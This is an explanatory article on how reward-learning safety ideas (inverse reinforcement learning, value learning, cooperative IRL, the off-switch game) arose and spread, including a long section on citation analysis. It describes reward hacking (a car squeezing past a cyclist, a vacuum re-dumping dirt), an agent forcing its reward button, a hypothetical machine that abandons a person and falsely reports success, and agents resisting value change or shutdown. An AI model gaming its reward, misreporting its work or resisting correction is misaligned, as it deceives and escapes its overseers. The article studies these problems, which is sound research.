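# How machine-learning subfields took up or ignored early reward-learning safety ideas

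## The ideas and the four research communities around 2015

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that studies how machines get their goals from people. An engineer can write a goal as a formula or let the machine infer it from what people do, say or choose. Around 2015, a small group of researchers who worried about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) argued that this choice mattered a lot. They said that written goals tend to be wrong and that machines might instead learn what people value, though a machine that learns may lack the concepts a person's goal depends on. Researchers in robotics and machine learning had their own reasons to care about these points, and a few had been working on them for fifteen years. Some of the ideas later became routine in those fields, while others hardly spread.

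### A reward function and two ways to get it wrong

An agent is any system that observes its situation and picks actions, such as a program that steers a car. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick them. A reward function scores the agent's states or actions, and in reinforcement learning engineers train the agent to maximise the total score, usually counting later scores slightly less than earlier ones. Stuart Russell gives backgammon as an example in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Every position scores zero until the game ends, and the final position scores between −192 and +192. This reward function takes one sentence to write down, even though good play takes years to learn, which is why researchers like to define a task by its reward.

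Driving has more to keep track of. Engineers typically describe each state s by a list of features, meaning measurable properties such as speed or distance to the kerb, and give each feature a weight. Writing φ(s) for the features and w for the weights, the reward is

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_dφ_d(s).

Because this is a weighted sum, anyone can score a whole manoeuvre by totalling each feature over the manoeuvre, multiplying each total by its weight and adding the results. This ignores the discount on later scores.

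Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a street with a 30 km/h limit. The person in the car scores the next five seconds of driving by giving one point for every ten metres of progress, taking off two points for each second above the limit, and taking off ten for passing a cyclist too closely. The car's designer mistakenly takes off only one point per second of speeding and leaves out the penalty for close passes.

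| Manoeuvre | Progress | Seconds speeding | Close passes | Person's reward | Designer's reward | Designer's, weight fixed | Designer's, feature added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pass wide and fast | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Squeeze past | 4 | 0 | 1 | −6 | 4 | 4 | −6 |

The designer's reward ranks the three manoeuvres in the opposite order to the person's. This difference between the reward an agent gets and what people want from it is called reward misspecification. A car trained on the designer's reward squeezes past the cyclist. This is reward hacking, which means behaviour that scores well on the given reward but fails at what people wanted.

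The missing feature does more damage than the wrong weight and is harder to repair. If progress and speeding are the only features, waiting scores 2w₁ and squeezing past scores 4w₁. Waiting therefore scores higher only if w₁ is negative, but a car with a negative w₁ does best by not moving at all. A more sophisticated formula doesn't help, because squeezing past a cyclist and driving past an empty kerb at the same speed produce the same two numbers, and any function of those numbers gives them the same score. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* reprints Russell's more general point from 2014 that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, a system that optimises it will often push the others to extreme values. Here the unconstrained variable is the gap between the car and the bicycle.

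Value learning is the proposal that a machine should learn what people want instead of working from a fixed objective. In the example, the car might estimate the weights by watching the person drive. This could well fix the penalty on speeding, but it can't supply the penalty on close passes, because the car has no feature for them. This is called feature mismatch, where a person's goal depends on features the learner doesn't have.

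### Inferring a reward from behaviour

By 2015 there was already a technical field that estimated rewards from behaviour. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, had posed the problem in three pages at a conference on learning theory, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formulated it mathematically. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a policy, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from a known policy, or recordings of it, and looks for the reward. The 2000 paper made the problem easier by assuming that the learner knows all the states, actions and probabilities of moving between states, and that the demonstrator behaves optimally.

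For a finite set of states, Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards fit. Label the actions so that the expert takes action 1 in every state. Let P₁ be the table of probabilities of moving between states under that action, Pₐ the same table for another action a, γ the discount on later rewards, and R the list of rewards, one per state. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

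(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every state.

The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward from acting as the expert does from there on. The factor in front of it compares where the expert's action leads with where action a leads. The condition is therefore that switching to another action never leads, on average, to a state of higher value.

But a reward of zero everywhere also satisfies the condition, whatever the expert does. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* treats this degeneracy, in which many rewards explain the same behaviour, as the key issue. For example, a driver who waits behind a cyclist may fear hitting them, dislike overtaking, or be in no hurry. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell picked the reward that makes the expert's action beat the next best by the widest margin, with a penalty on large rewards that pushes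 most of them to zero. Linear programming can solve this problem. For cases where only sample recordings of behaviour exist, they had another method, which uses the weighted sum of features from the car example. They inferred a reward instead of simply copying the expert because, as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A copied policy breaks when the road changes, but the reward can still guide a new policy.

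Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship learning via inverse reinforcement learning*, got around degeneracy by giving up on finding the true reward. They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features. The value of any policy is then the weights times the policy's expected feature totals, so a learner whose totals are close to the expert's will do about as well as the expert, whatever the true weights are. Their algorithm goes round a loop:

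1. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
2. Train a new policy on those weights with ordinary reinforcement learning, and add it to the list.
3. Stop when the margin is small, and use a policy, or a mixture of policies, whose feature totals nearly match the expert's.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after few iterations and that the resulting policy performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, even if the learner never recovers it.

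The theorem holds only for rewards built from the known features, meaning those on the learner's list. In the street example, suppose the expert always waits behind the cyclist, so that the totals are 2 for progress and 0 for speeding. A learner without a feature for close passes can match those totals exactly by squeezing past the cyclist half the time and stopping dead the other half. On the person's reward, the expert scores 2 and this learner averages −3.

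### Value learning before 2016

Value learning, as a proposal for machines far more capable than people, began separately. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, started from a complaint about reinforcement learning itself: an agent built to maximise rewards has a goal that doesn't match human goals. If a passenger presses a button to reward good driving, a sufficiently clever agent of this kind does best by getting the button pressed, one way or another. Dewey proposed giving the agent a pool of possible utility functions, each of which scores a whole history of events, and a probability for each that shifts as evidence comes in. The agent picks the action a with the highest value of

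Σₕ P(h | a) Σ_U P(U | h) U(h),

where h runs over the histories that might follow and U over the pool. For such an agent a button press is a clue to what the passenger wants. A press that the agent forced is a poor clue, so forcing it gains nothing.

The difficulty in Dewey's proposal lies entirely in P(U | h), the step from events to probable values. Dewey's value learners work only "so long as we provide them with an idea of what constitutes evidence". IRL researchers had already started on that problem. Bayesian IRL, published in 2007, computes a probability for each candidate reward from demonstrations, on the assumption that people choose better actions more often. The result is nearly the same object that Dewey later proposed, a probability distribution over possible goals. Dewey gave no sign of having seen this work. The paper's eight references include I. J. Good's 1965 speculation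 about ultraintelligent machines, Russell's textbook and Eliezer Yudkowsky on global risk, but no IRL paper.

*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) addresses a problem that Dewey's proposal raises. An agent that expects its values to change may have a reason to block the change or speed it up. Armstrong suggested an "indifferent" agent, which gains no utility from doing either, as a template for more complicated designs.

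The fullest early statement of these ideas is *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. It first explains why written goals fail. Its main example is Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a system to recognise happy faces and voices, then build a machine that brings about as many of them as possible. The highest count would come from vast numbers of tiny, easily made animatronic dolls, because nothing in the goal requires the faces to be human-sized or to belong to beings with moral worth. If dolls were banned, the machine would switch to the next easiest way to raise the count. Hibbard conceded the flaw in 2012, and Hibbard (2014) argued for learning human values statistically instead of writing rules.

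Learning from labelled examples moves the same problem to the training data, which may cover every dimension its makers thought of and still miss one. Soares asks how a learner could identify the dimensions its data barely cover and ask its operators sensible questions about them. A naive learner might ask so many questions about irrelevant details, such as wind patterns, that its operators lose interest before it asks about important ones, such as whether brains matter.

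He also describes a stranger failure, which he calls ontology identification. Programmers want a machine to make diamond, and label their examples by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Later the machine adopts a more accurate model of physics, in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. Nothing in the new model is marked as a carbon atom, so the labels no longer refer to anything. This happens because the machine's concepts have advanced beyond its programmers', whereas the car in the street example had fewer concepts than the person.

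Soares knew the IRL literature, or at least its founding paper, and judged that existing versions "do not capture the full problem". For example, suppose an operator's friend needs to go into hiding. The machine could take the friend to safety, or it could abandon the friend, report success and spend the savings on the operator. Based on what the operator sees, the second option may look better. The objection applies when what people observe differs from what is true. In the problems of 2000 and 2004, the learner sees the full state, so this difference never arises, but few real households would satisfy that assumption. Soares still thought more work on IRL might be a good start. However, the report contains no algorithm or experiment, so a machine-learning researcher who agreed with all of it would have had nothing to run.

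Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) brought these concerns to a wider audience with *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, published in the magazine of the main American AI association. They illustrate a wrong objective with an example from Russell's textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner, asked to clean up as much dirt as possible, repeatedly dumps out its container and cleans up the same dirt. The reward should have been for a clean floor. For powerful systems, they cite Soares on how hard it is to write preferences down, and shortly afterwards they cite the IRL papers of 1998 and 2000 as a possible way to learn them. The passage is short, in an article that also covers labour markets, autonomous weapons and computer security, but it cites the safety and IRL literatures together.

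### Who worked on what

The safety community, meaning researchers and organisations whose stated motive is to prevent harm from advanced AI, was small in 2015 and published mostly outside the main conferences. Its centres included MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Armstrong worked. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced Soares's text as the last of six technical reports, and an ethics workshop at a 2016 AI conference later accepted a revised version. Armstrong's paper also appeared at a workshop. Dewey had published at the 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence, a specialist meeting that accepted 28 full papers and 26 short ones from 103 submissions. Value learning was not the community's main interest. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, gives about five pages to the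 theory of reliable agents, including decision theory and reasoning under logical uncertainty, and about two to specifying values.

Robotics and human-robot interaction had more practical aims, such as building a machine that walks, drives or hands over a cup without hurting anyone. Researchers published at robotics conferences such as ICRA and Robotics: Science and Systems, and at a separate conference on human-robot interaction. They had been teaching robots by demonstration since long before IRL; Abbeel and Ng's references include a neural network that learned to steer a road vehicle in 1989. Ge's course slides, *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe uses of the reward-based version by then, including simulated highway driving, styles of parking, and a four-legged robot whose reward combined 25 features. When features are picked by hand, a missing one is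 an ordinary engineering fault. The robot stumbles and somebody adds the feature. Engineers can take such a fault seriously without a theory of superintelligence, and they don't need to write a paper about it.

IRL researchers overlapped heavily with roboticists but did more theoretical work, and they sent much of it to ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and to general AI conferences. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) trace the field to Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work in control theory and give two motives for it. One is scientific, to model how bees forage or birds sing, and the other is to teach machines by example. A Bayesian version of IRL appeared in 2007 and a maximum-entropy version in 2008, and by 2015 researchers were fitting rewards with neural networks. In most of this work, success meant reproducing the demonstrated skill. Researchers rarely asked whether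 the inferred reward was safe to give to a much stronger optimiser.

Mainstream machine learning, which met at NIPS (now NeurIPS), ICML and the young ICLR, mostly took the reward as given. Its best-known success in reinforcement learning was a system that learned to play Atari games from the screen, with the game's displayed score as the reward. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes a field whose methods assume stable rewards and whose results came from tasks with a single clear reward. In 2015 Russell complained on Edge, a website of essays by scientists, that AI had followed operations research, statistics and economics "in treating the utility function as exogenously specified". Because researchers by convention treated a game's score as the goal, they had little reason to notice that the two could differ. A modest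 line of work on preference-based reinforcement learning was among the exceptions. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which put reward hacking in terms this audience used, did not appear until 2016.

Russell belonged to two of these communities. He had posed the IRL problem and co-written its first algorithms, and he had also co-written the textbook from which much of the field learned AI. Commenters in *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the textbook's 2009 edition already mentions Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro, two early writers on AI risk. Soares quotes Russell in support of his central argument. The ideas were therefore never wholly foreign to machine learning, since one of the people arguing for them had founded IRL, the subfield best placed to act on them.

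Other machine-learning researchers also had some contact with safety writers. The research priorities document thanks Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and the roboticist Leslie Pack Kaelbling, along with Hibbard and MIRI's Luke Muehlhauser. Hibbard thanks Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard text on reinforcement learning, for suggestions on his own book. Safety writers also drew on machine-learning research. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post on Arbital, a site that safety writers used, reworks Abbeel and Ng's algorithm as a game between two learners.

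An open letter based on the priorities had drawn nearly 7,000 signatures by the time the article came out. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that hosts the letter, later counted over 8,000, including those of Russell and the president of the AI association. The signatures are weak evidence of interest in value learning, because signing committed nobody to work on it. Grants were a firmer sign. One grant abstract published by the institute proposes to align a machine's values with people's through a "cooperative, game-theoretic extension" of IRL, which would treat the human as a player in the game and not just as someone to watch.

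## What citation data show and what they miss

Researchers who take an idea from another field usually cite a source for it, and citation indexes now hold the reference lists of many millions of papers. In principle, anyone can check whether roboticists and the safety writers of 2015 cited each other. Several groups have used such data to measure AI safety research. The one map that covers reward learning in detail places its papers in robotics, well away from the writing on AI risk. This is good evidence that the two literatures were separate, but weaker evidence that the ideas were, because researchers can use an idea without citing it or cite a paper without using its ideas.

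### Sorting papers by who cites whom

Citation clustering sorts papers into groups without anyone reading them. A program treats each paper as a point and each citation as a line between points, then looks for groups with many lines inside them and few lines between them. In a common version, each paper starts in its own group, and the program keeps moving papers into neighbouring groups as long as this raises a score. The score counts the citations inside groups and subtracts a penalty that grows with group size, because otherwise putting every paper in one group would score highest.

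Suppose a paper on household robots has fifteen citation links, twelve to robotics papers and three to papers on AI risk. The program will most likely group it with robotics. Each paper gets only one group, so the map shows a robotics paper even if its central argument came from the AI risk papers. But two papers that describe the same problem in different words can still end up in the same group if they cite the same earlier papers, a connection that a keyword search would miss.

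In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used a map of this kind to look for safety research on robustness (keeping systems from failing in unusual or hostile conditions), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and reward learning. The map belongs to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and draws on several large indexes and the preprint server arXiv.

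The first step was to take keywords from three summaries of safety research. Nine of the phrases concerned reward learning. Some were ordinary technical terms, such as "inverse reinforcement learning", "imitation learning" and "human feedback". Others were used more by safety writers: "value learning", "corrigibility" (a system's readiness to accept correction), "wireheading" (an agent tampering with its own reward signal) and "specification gaming" (another name for reward hacking). A cluster made the first list if at least 5% of its papers contained a keyword and at least half of its papers were about AI. The 5% threshold is deliberately low. A cluster of 435 papers meets it with 22 matches, even if the other 413 papers use quite different words.

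This gave 42 clusters. Toner and Acharya then read 20 to 30 recent titles from each and removed the clusters on other topics, such as spelling correction and health records, which left 13. They drew a random sample of papers from each of the 13, judged the titles and abstracts by hand, and dropped any cluster where less than 40% of the sample looked relevant. Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers. Three of these, with 4,039 papers in total, concern reward learning.

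| Main content of the cluster | Papers | Relevant, main text | Relevant, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots that learn from people and work with them, mostly by demonstration | 2,252 | 68% | 68% |
| IRL, human feedback, demonstrations and other interactive set-ups | 1,352 | 81% | 56% |
| People training robots through teaching and feedback | 435 | 62% | 59% |

The last two columns should match, but they differ by 25 percentage points for the IRL cluster. Toner and Acharya chose their samples to give a ten-point margin of error, which takes about a hundred papers, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. They may have changed their definition of reward learning, since they call imitation learning, where a robot copies behaviour without necessarily inferring a reward, a borderline case. But that change should have affected the demonstration-heavy first cluster most, and its figure is the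 same in both columns. Perhaps one table kept an older number. With either figure, all three clusters meet the 40% threshold, but the number of relevant papers could be about 2,900 or about 2,550.

All three clusters fall within human-robot interaction, and their most-cited works are old. A 2009 survey by Brenna Argall and colleagues of how robots learn from demonstration is cited most, followed by Abbeel and Ng's 2004 paper and Ng and Russell's 2000 paper. The two most-cited robustness papers date from 2014 and 2015. Robustness research hardly existed before then and grew very rapidly afterwards, while reward learning already had a steady output in the early 2010s and grew more gradually. Reward learning was therefore an active research area in robotics before most of the safety writing on it appeared.

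Toner and Acharya themselves wrote that reward learning may be "a more awkward fit" under AI safety than robustness or interpretability. They knew of individual researchers who worked on it out of concern about misspecified goals, but much of the research in the clusters was done for other purposes, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. This is about what one would expect if safety writers and roboticists had arrived at the same technique for different reasons.

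The robotics label may not hold for all reward learning. Toner and Acharya point out that work using deep reinforcement learning might sit in a cluster mostly about ordinary deep reinforcement learning, which their screening would discard. They were therefore most likely to miss the reward-learning research closest to mainstream machine learning. Their list of leading papers also favours older ones, since a paper from 2004 has had more years to collect citations than one from 2017. The clusters come from a version of the map that predates a major update in August 2021, before chatbots trained on human feedback reached the public. The original clusters no longer existed after the update, so Toner and Acharya had to give the nearest match for each.

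They also found a cluster of 1,268 papers that didn't meet their criteria because fewer than half counted as AI research. Its most-cited work is Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, a popular book from 2005 predicting that machines would overtake human intelligence within decades. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", from 2016, is second, followed by Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*. AI researchers wrote "Concrete Problems" for other AI researchers, but its citation links placed it with futurism and philosophy. Only about 41% of the cluster was relevant to safety.

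The placement of "Concrete Problems" suggests that, in the years the map covers, the people citing it were more often discussing AI risk in general than building robots that learn rewards. It doesn't rule out many links to robotics, because a paper can have a hundred of them and still be placed elsewhere if it has more links to another field.

### Measuring traffic between fields

A cluster map shows which papers group together but not how much one field cites another. Raw citation counts don't measure this well either, because large fields attract more citations than small ones regardless of merit. The usual correction compares the observed count with the number expected if authors cited papers without regard to field.

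Suppose a collection of papers contains 10,000 citations, and roboticists wrote a tenth of the papers and safety researchers another tenth. If fields made no difference, the roboticists would make 1,000 of the citations and 100 of those would go to safety papers. If only 20 do, the ratio is 20/100 = 0.2, or a fifth of the chance level. A ratio above 1 would mean that roboticists favour safety papers. In general, for citations from field i to field j,

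expected citations = (Nᵢ/N) × (Nⱼ/N) × C,

where Nᵢ and Nⱼ are the numbers of papers in the two fields, N is the number of papers overall and C the number of citations.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, applied this formula to 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. They divided the papers into computer vision, machine learning, language processing, web research and general AI. Vision papers cited other vision papers at about 5.3 times the expected rate, and the equivalent ratios for language processing and web research were 4.6 and 4.4. Over the whole period, the only citations between fields that clearly exceeded the expected rate were those from vision papers to machine-learning papers, at a ratio of 1.1. Machine-learning papers cited each of the other four fields at no more than 0.3 times the expected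 rate.

The imbalance in citations also grew over time. Citations to machine learning rose from 0.8 to 1.3 among vision papers and from 0.6 to 1.1 among language-processing papers. Li and colleagues suspect that machine learning draws more on statistics and similar disciplines than on neighbouring AI fields.

They describe a baseline that preserves how many citations each field makes and receives, but their formula uses numbers of papers instead. If one field's reference lists are twice as long as everyone else's, its ratio towards every other field roughly doubles, even if it cites the same mix of fields. This probably can't explain the gap between 5.3 and 0.3, but correcting for it could easily erase the difference between 1.1 and 1.0.

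The study also has no robotics conference and no category for safety research, so it can't show how much the two fields cited each other. Even its machine-learning category would leave out most of the early safety literature, because Li and colleagues removed workshop papers and kept only papers of more than six pages from 13 conferences. That excludes the workshop papers by Armstrong and Soares, and Dewey's paper appeared at a conference outside the 13. But Ng and Russell's paper and Abbeel and Ng's both appeared at ICML, which the study covers.

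Still, the results provide a useful baseline. Machine-learning papers cite computer vision and language processing at 0.3 or less of the expected rate, and nobody thinks the field has shut those out. If machine-learning papers turned out to cite safety research at 0.2 of the expected rate, that alone would not show that the field had shut safety out, since low ratios are normal for ideas from outside it.

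### The size of safety research

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of CSET, counts safety papers differently, using a model it trained to identify them individually among hundreds of millions of articles. Its 2025 post *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. The yearly number roughly quadrupled over that period. Safety articles averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles overall. The previous year's edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, put the safety average at 33.

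Toner and Acharya's eight clusters came to less than 1% of AI research, and the difference from ETO's figure probably has a lot to do with definitions. ETO uses a very broad definition that includes security and related concerns, and it warns that its model sometimes picks the wrong papers. Robert Bosch, which makes car parts and household appliances, is among the ten companies with the most safety articles, with 93. Some of those articles may well concern learned rewards, but the company has plenty of other reasons to write about safe machines.

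The data now run from 2019 to 2024, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* (2026). ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors and gives their share of the total as 21%, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. The American articles average 48 citations each, and the 6,772 Chinese ones average 35.5.

Citations are spread very unevenly around these averages. Of the American articles, 1,643 are among the most-cited tenth of safety research for their year, with an average of 235 citations each. That works out to about two thirds of the citations for these articles, which make up about 14% of the total. Most safety papers are cited far less than the average, and a handful of popular topics could account for the field's lead over AI research in general.

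The revisions between editions are also larger than they look. American authors contributed to 30% of the 45,000 articles in the 2025 figures, or about 13,500. The newer window drops 2018 and adds 2024, a year with many more papers, so the American count should have risen, but it fell by about 1,700. Real research output can't explain that fall, and ETO says it has changed both its data on authors' affiliations and its classification of research fields. The apparent American decline between the two editions therefore mostly reflects changes in ETO's method.

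Other counts at least show the same upward trend. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a LessWrong post, found over a hundred times as many safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2026 as in 2019. But none of these totals separates reward learning from other safety work, so they can't show whether researchers took up the 2015 proposals or moved on to other problems.

### Counting citations to a single paper

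Citation counts for the key early papers depend heavily on where one looks. The obvious papers to check are "Concrete Problems", the 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues on learning rewards from human comparisons, and the paper that introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a game in which a robot tries to maximize a human's reward without knowing at the start what that reward is.

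Li and colleagues report that "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design behind today's language models, has 206,819 citations in Google Scholar and 6,466 in OpenAlex, a free index. That is a 32-fold difference. Their table of leading papers, also drawn from OpenAlex, lists the same paper with 21,210. They explain that OpenAlex mainly counts citations from formally published work and keeps separate records for a paper's preprint and conference versions, whereas Google Scholar tends to combine them.

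Li and colleagues argue that such errors barely affect comparisons within one index, because the same rules apply to every paper. This is reasonable for averages over thousands of papers, but not for comparisons of two or three, because the rules can affect each paper differently. "Concrete Problems" circulated as a preprint, while the CIRL paper and Christiano's also have conference versions. An index that counts versions separately may split the citations of those two papers but not those of "Concrete Problems".

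Even with a perfect index, citation totals would partly measure the size of a paper's audience. ETO counts more than 130,000 English-language articles on large language models from 2019 to 2024, and about 23,000 on autonomy, a category that includes self-driving vehicles and systems of several cooperating agents. If one in every hundred articles in each area cited a particular paper, the language-model paper would collect about 1,300 citations and the autonomy paper about 230, although both had spread equally well among their potential users. Audience size could therefore explain part of any citation gap between Christiano's paper and CIRL, because language-model researchers had much more use for Christiano's.

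### Reading the reference lists

Citations also serve different purposes. Some are ceremonial, meaning that an author cites a well-known work to show that a topic matters and then makes no use of it. A paper on robot grasping that cites *Superintelligence* only in its opening sentence counts as one citation, as does a paper that tests one of Bostrom's arguments. Toner and Acharya suspect that many papers cite Moravec's *Mind Children* only as a reference for "Moravec's paradox", the observation that machines find perception and movement harder than abstract reasoning.

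The opposite error is uncredited use, where an idea becomes so familiar that people stop citing its source. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". It is common in reinforcement learning, where papers routinely discount later rewards, as Ng and Russell did, without citing the economists who used discounting decades earlier. A fully absorbed idea can therefore look abandoned in a citation index. If mainstream researchers came to treat reward hacking as ordinary vocabulary, citations to the papers that introduced it would level off just as the idea was reaching the most people.

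Independent discovery leaves no citations either. A roboticist who sees a machine exploit a badly chosen reward can work out what went wrong without help from the safety community. This was probably more likely because much of the early safety argument appeared on forums and sites such as Arbital, where roboticists had little reason to look. For the same reason, citation data miss some of the influence of machine-learning research on safety writing. CSET's map indexes papers, including arXiv preprints, so it has no entry for Arbital's reworking of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, an example of safety writers using IRL.

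Keyword searches add their own bias, because each community searches for the words it already uses. Toner and Acharya's list of keywords includes "reward learning" but not "preference-based reinforcement learning", the name of a line of work that began before 2015. It also omits "learning from demonstration", which describes most of the work in the largest reward-learning cluster. The clustering captured those papers because enough of their neighbours used a listed term, but a keyword search alone would have missed many of them. A list of papers compiled from safety organisations' websites would have a different bias, because it would include minor papers by their staff and miss a more influential one by a student elsewhere.

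A reference-list check avoids some of these problems. The checker chooses papers by their technical content, whatever terms they use, then reads each bibliography to see which communities' work it cites. Reading the sentence around each citation is just as important, because it shows whether the paper builds on the work, disputes it or only mentions it.

In an early value-learning paper, Soares cites Ng and Russell. A citation index would record this as one link from safety research to IRL, but the surrounding text shows that he had engaged with the method and found it inadequate. Dewey, in another early value-learning paper, cites no IRL work, so an index would record nothing, even though Bayesian IRL bore directly on his proposal. Only someone who knows both literatures would notice the gap, and even then it's hard to say whether Dewey hadn't heard of the method or thought it irrelevant.

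Sorting references by community takes judgement too. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), formally defines the value alignment problem for machines that should help people and "pose no unwarranted risks". Its stated motive makes it a safety paper, but all four authors worked in the same Berkeley department, and two of them, Abbeel and Russell, had helped to found inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). If a later robotics paper cites CIRL, one checker could count it as robotics taking up an idea from the safety community, and another as IRL researchers citing their own colleagues. Both would be right, so a fair checker has to state which rule they used and whether the result holds under the other.

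CSET's keyword search would have caught this paper because its title contains "inverse reinforcement learning". Its abstract uses "value alignment", but the search list has "AI alignment" instead. Later researchers renamed CIRL games "assistance games", and a paper that used only that name and "value alignment" would have matched nothing on the list.

A reference-list check can't prove where an uncredited idea came from. Dates help a little by ruling out later papers as sources, and acknowledgements sometimes mention a conversation that the bibliography leaves out, as when Hibbard thanked Sutton. Wording can help more. Someone who writes "reward hacking" without a reference very likely picked up the phrase from other people, directly or indirectly. But if a researcher reports that a robot "found a loophole in the cost function", they may have noticed the problem independently while watching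 the robot.

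## Value learning as cooperation between human and robot

The value-learning proposals of 2011 to 2015 left open how a machine should behave while it is still learning what people want. In 2016 and 2017, researchers at Berkeley answered this mathematically with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a model of an off switch, and a method for interpreting badly written rewards. In all three, the robot is uncertain about its own reward and treats what people do as evidence about it. Roboticists used much of this mathematics, mostly to make robots easier to work with. Deep-learning researchers knew of it but mostly did not use it until 2025, when a Berkeley team made it work in a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

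Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the lead author of the CIRL paper, recalled that his adviser came back from a sabbatical and suggested an entirely new research direction, AI safety (*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, Future of Life Institute podcast interview, 2019). CIRL was their first attempt at it.

### The CIRL game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues criticized ordinary IRL for two reasons. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee and adopts the reward it infers will try to get coffee for itself, when it should try to get coffee for the person. Second, IRL assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible never shows the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do when the pot has sat on the hotplate too long.

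In a CIRL game, the reward depends on a parameter θ, which could be the list of weights from the driving example. Play goes as follows:

1. Chance draws a starting state and a value of θ from a distribution that both players know. Only the human sees θ.
2. Both players see the current state s and choose actions, aᴴ for the human and aᴿ for the robot.
3. Both score the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), and see what the other did.
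4. The state changes, and they return to step 2.

The best pair of policies maximises the expected total of these rewards, with later ones discounted. The players teach and ask questions whenever doing so raises the shared total, so nobody has to add a bonus for either.

Games in which two players know different things are usually extremely hard to solve. CIRL is much easier because θ is the only private fact. The game can be treated as a one-player problem with a hidden part, known as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the player is an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. Before each move, the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule listing an action for every possible θ. With 100 states and ten possible rewards, the hidden state has only 1,000 possible values. The robot also doesn't need to remember the whole history,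 because the current state and its probabilities for θ are enough to act on. The problem is still hard, though, because if the human has five actions, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, rules to choose from at every move.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a small example to show why an expert's demonstration may teach a robot poorly. A person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start.

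If θ is 0.49, the person slightly prefers staples to paperclips. An expert makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, acts on the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot concludes that they value both equally and makes 50 of each. These are worth 50, a gain of 4.1 that outweighs the 0.02 the person gave up.

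More generally, making one of each gives a total of 1 + 50 = 51, and making two staples gives 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ). One of each is therefore better than two staples when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.45). By symmetry, it is the best choice when θ is also below 51/92 (about 0.55). An expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

The group also tested teaching on a simulated grid with 500 randomly drawn rewards. A program played the human and steered for the first half of the time, then the robot took over from a random position. The "expert" version of the program went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the teaching version also visited other good areas. The robot did better after the teaching version on all three of the group's measures. No people took part, and the group acknowledged that a person can't be programmed to play the human's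 half of an optimal pair.

In the 2019 interview, Hadfield-Menell said he had had "incredible difficulty" explaining what the paper was for. He had come to see it as a new definition of rationality that applies to the person and the machine together instead of to the machine alone. He also stressed the paper's simplifications, including fixed human preferences and a fully visible world. Soares had objected to the assumption of full visibility in earlier IRL, since it rules out a robot that hides what it has done.

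### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used the same approach to ask when a robot would let a person turn it off. The robot can act without consulting the person, or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

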